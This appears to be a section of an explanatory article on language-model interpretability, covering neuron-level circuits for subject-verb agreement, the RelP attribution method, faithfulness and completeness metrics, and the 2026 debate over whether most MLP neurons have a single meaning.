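Many of the features are narrower than "plural". One responds specifically to plural nouns for people, such as "children". Another promotes plural verbs only when other words separate the subject from the verb, much like the long-range number units of the LSTM. In Pythia, only some of the features that mark plural nouns affect the verb. Researchers who study autoencoder features instead of neurons therefore still need to distinguish the information a model encodes from the information it uses.

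The choice of verbs also matters. A search using only "is" and "are" could pick up features for the progressive ("is going"), and one using only "has" and "have" could pick up features for the perfect ("has gone"). Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore measured the preference for singular or plural across many verb pairs.

Features for singular nouns and singular verbs were less effective than their plural counterparts. This is further evidence that Pythia marks only the plural, a pattern linguists call a privative distinction. By contrast, the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied had one unit for plural subjects and another for singular ones.

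Part of this asymmetry could come from the autoencoder. Suppose a model represents the two values symmetrically, placing "dog" at $d - s$ and "dogs" at $d + s$. An autoencoder can describe the pair with a "dog" feature equal to $d - s$ and a "plural" feature equal to $2s$, which takes one feature for the singular and two for the plural. A symmetrical description, with features for $d$, $-s$ and $+s$, takes two for each. Training limits the number of active features per token, which favours the shorter description. There would then be no singular feature to find, even though the model itself represents both values symmetrically. A useful check would be to shift activations by the average difference between singular and plural nouns, without an autoencoder.

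### The same neuron before and after the output matrix

Superposition applies to any set of neurons, but MLP neurons have an advantage over most of the alternatives, because the nonlinear function gives them a privileged basis, as the first section explained. The block's output has no such basis, because it only adds up the neurons' output vectors $w_i$, each multiplied by the neuron's activation $a_i$:

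$$\text{MLP output} = \sum_i a_i w_i.$$

If a neuron changes from 0 to 2 and its output vector is (0.3, −0.1, 0.4, 0.2), all four coordinates of the output change. In Llama 3.1 8B the output has 4,096 coordinates, so a change in one neuron before the matrix can change thousands of coordinates after it.

Earlier comparisons between neurons and autoencoder features had often used the coordinates of the MLP output as the "neurons". Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison in Llama 3.1 8B with the activations before the output matrix. Their task was subject–verb agreement, with four kinds of sentence from the collection that Solinsky and Pakhomov also drew on:

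| Sentence so far | Correct verb |
|---|---|
| The parents | are |
| The secretaries near the cars | have |
| The athlete that the managers | like |
| The athlete that the managers like | does |

They looked for the smallest circuit that reproduces the model's choice of verb. A circuit is a set of units, with or without the connections between them. They measured the choice by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the correct verb minus its raw score for the wrong one.

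### Faithfulness and completeness

A good circuit should be enough to produce the behaviour, and the model should lose the behaviour without it. Let $m(M)$ be the average logit difference in the intact model, $m(\varnothing)$ the average with every unit ablated, $m(C)$ the average with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $m(\bar C)$ the average with the circuit itself ablated. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

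Ablation here sets each unit to its own average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. If the logit difference is 4 in the intact model, 0.5 with everything ablated, 3.65 with everything outside the circuit ablated, and 1.2 with only the circuit ablated, then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.2.

Completeness accounts for redundancy. Suppose four neurons are copies and any one of them is enough to choose the verb. A circuit that contains one copy has a faithfulness of 1, a perfect score. But ablating that circuit leaves the other three copies working, so its completeness is also 1, which is a poor score. Only a circuit with all four copies scores well on both measures.

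### How the attribution works

Testing every possible circuit is out of the question, so Arora and colleagues scored each neuron separately and kept the highest. They used a method called RelP, which they and another group developed at the same time. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. Run the model on "The parents" and on "The parent", and record every neuron's activation. Say one neuron has 2.0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, a difference of 1.5.
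2. Compute the logit difference between "are" and "is" after "The parents".
3. Treat some quantities as constants: the weights that attention gives to earlier words, the divisor in each rescaling step, and one factor in the nonlinear function. The output stays the same, but its dependence on each neuron becomes much simpler.
4. Work backwards from the logit difference to find how much it would change per unit of the neuron's activation in this simplified model. Say the answer is 0.2.
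5. Multiply the two numbers to get a score of 0.3, and average the scores over 300 pairs of sentences.
6. Keep the $k$ neurons with the highest scores, and measure faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs in the original model.

Step 3 avoids a problem with using ordinary slopes to measure an input's effect. Llama's nonlinear function is $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)$ rises from 0 to 1. At $x = -1.28$ the function reaches its lowest value, −0.28, and its slope is zero, so a method that used this slope would assign the input no effect. Step 3 holds $\sigma(x)$ fixed at 0.22, which makes the slope 0.22, and multiplying that by −1.28 gives the function's value of −0.28.

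Llama's MLP neurons also multiply two numbers. Crediting each factor with the whole product would count the product twice, so RelP halves the slope at every such multiplication.

They compared RelP with integrated gradients, this time varying each neuron's activation between its values in the two sentences instead of starting from zero. This takes ten backward passes through the model, compared with one for RelP.

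### About 200 neurons for agreement

With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP outputs, though autoencoder features still did somewhat better. With RelP, MLP activations did as well as autoencoder features, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues got similar results in two Gemma 2 models, and when they scored neurons without the contrasting sentence.

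These 200 are about 0.04% of Llama's MLP neurons. Since completeness was also close to its ideal value, few neurons outside the circuit seem to duplicate its function. This is stronger evidence of localisation than finding a small set of neurons that predicts grammatical number, because it concerns what the model uses.

This comparison somewhat favored the autoencoder features, because Arora and colleagues allowed a circuit to include the error term, which is the part of the original vector that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Neurons have no error term. Autoencoders also tend to split one concept into several narrower features, or to leave a general feature inactive on cases that a more specific one covers.

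Still, the figure of 200 depends on what was counted and which sentences were tested. The same neuron at two different words counts as two units, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller. But the count covers only MLP neurons. It leaves out the attention heads, which stay intact and have to carry grammatical number from the subject to the verb, so the full mechanism has more parts. The sentences also follow four fixed templates, and agreement in ordinary text may need more neurons.

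A circuit's connections are much less compact than its neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach just over 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Single neurons can still have large effects. Arora and colleagues changed the strength of one neuron that promotes capital cities while a model answered 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In most cases, this changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

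### The claim that most neurons have one job

Arora and colleagues show that few neurons are needed for agreement, but they don't show that each of those neurons has a clear meaning. Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons do have a clear meaning. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped popularise the idea of superposition.

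In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, which in current models can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The two signs push the residual stream in opposite directions. Counting poles separately makes neurons look less polysemantic, because a neuron with one job for each sign counts as two single-job poles rather than one polysemantic neuron.

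Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures to a process the essay calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron first responds to one pattern during training and then spreads to related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic. Another neuron, described in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, responded to "pr", to some Bengali text and to seemingly random characters in web addresses. The Bengali, once translated, and the web addresses, once decoded, also contained "pr" words.

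Even the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and cars may have a single meaning. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes, which also responds to foxes' faces. After some ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's design, which left its size and training data unchanged, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on which activations are strong enough to include and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so a lower threshold brings in more meanings. Related idioms in two languages, for example, might count as one thing or two. On a few small samples, the share of acceptable neurons was closer to 97% when only strong activations were included and the test was whether a mixture was arbitrary.

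Comparisons with earlier work are therefore risky. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable by its most generous measure. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in the same model have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points. But the tools and the definition both changed, and Mowshowitz warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

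Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's standard for a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The same disagreement applies to the tense neuron that Bau and colleagues found, which also responds weakly to "videos". Under Cammarata's approach, this would probably count as one job with an offshoot, while a stricter observer would count two jobs. Either way, editing the neuron could affect both kinds of word.

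### What a neuron adds, not what activates it

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap define a neuron's meaning by what it contributes to the model's output as well as by what activates it. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so its contribution may be consistent even when its inputs look unrelated.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one neuron responds to text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is clearly polysemantic, but in both cases it pushes the model's output toward "John". An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

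Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Unlike Cammarata, they measured single occasions, so a neuron could still add one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative.

They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. So facts in this model are distributed, but over neurons that people can understand. The same could be true of grammatical number.

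Suppose an invented neuron behaves as follows:

| Text | Activation | Effect on the next word |
|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns | +5 | plural verbs more likely |
| Joint subjects, such as "Tom and Mary" | +4 | plural verbs more likely |
| Headlines | +1 | plural verbs slightly more likely |
| Dates | −4 | plural verbs less likely |

Counting every kind of text gives this neuron four meanings. Counting only positive activations gives three, and leaving out those below half the maximum gives two. The neuron has one meaning if judged by what it adds when its activation is positive. Reading only the top examples would give a fifth answer, which would depend on the text collection, as it did for BERT's neuron for songs and historical events.

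### How much of the model the strong activations explain

If only strong activations have clear meanings, it matters whether the model needs the weak ones. Goodfire tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLP neurons into groups called experts and uses only some experts for each token. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of expert activations at each token raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

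Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's meanings by its circuits. They trace which earlier units drive the neuron and which later ones use its output, and group similar patterns into modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were polysemantic. Given only a written description of a neuron, a language model distinguished passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy contrast, since a description of only the general topic could often be enough.

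A small rise in average loss can also hide serious damage to grammar. Suppose a construction affects one token in 100, and the model normally predicts those tokens about as well as others. If ablation tripled the loss on those tokens alone, average loss would rise by only 2%. Testing the model on minimal pairs before and after ablating the weak activations would show whether it still gets agreement right.

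In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) recounted the neurons Goodfire had kept. Goodfire had kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but left untouched one expert that is always active. Including that expert raised the share to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced the share to 12% for the same rise in loss.

inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 models need at each token to stay within the same 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs is about 20 times higher. The number rose with size in all four families of ordinary, single-expert models:

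| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models use a smaller percentage of their neurons for a linguistic property, but a larger number of them. The comparison between ELMo and BERT also depends on whether neurons are measured as a percentage or a count.

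A linguistic property can depend on very few neurons even in a model that uses a great many. The 8-billion-parameter Granite model needs about 170,000 neurons per token, while Arora and colleagues needed about 200 for agreement in Llama, which is about the same size. These results don't conflict, because the Granite neurons have to preserve nearly all of the model's ability to predict every next token, whereas the Llama neurons only have to preserve the contrast between two forms of a verb in four kinds of sentence.

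Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also be less selective than they appear. Expert neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens the model sent to them. But in two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm grouped the same tokens. Much of the apparent selectivity in those two models therefore comes from sorting the tokens rather than from the neurons. inneratom-ai hasn't yet tested this in the model Goodfire used.

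The choice of text is also a difficulty, because a neuron that has one meaning on ordinary web text may have others on text that nobody tested. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both Goodfire publications, testingthewaters (2026) argues that a main purpose of interpretability is to explain unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

### Units smaller and larger than a neuron

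Some researchers still work with individual neurons but divide each one into smaller units. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, 2026) assigns concepts to ranges of a neuron's activation. For example, if a neuron's activation were around 0.3 on plural nouns and around 0.9 on past-tense verbs, an edit could target plural nouns by changing the activation only when it was near 0.3. Editing ranges did substantially less damage to other concepts than switching off whole neurons.

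Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, divide a neuron's weights instead, without running the model on any text. They score how well the weights match the vector for each word in the vocabulary. Neurons with one coherent concept tend to match a few words strongly and most others hardly at all, which gives the scores a high kurtosis. The method searches for rotations of the weights that maximize this kurtosis.

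*Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) finds sets of MLP neurons that are active together. The sets for the days of the week share core neurons, and each day also has its own neurons that promote or suppress finer distinctions. Ranking neurons for "day of the week" should therefore favour the core neurons, and ranking them for "Monday" should favour those specific to Monday, although both rankings describe the same part of the model.

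The best unit also depends on the task. Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their inputs and outputs and used them to detect harmful text and to steer models. Steering with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods, but detection was usually worse than with classifiers trained on labelled examples. A probe on many neurons may likewise detect tense better than a few neurons can, even where those few are enough to change it.
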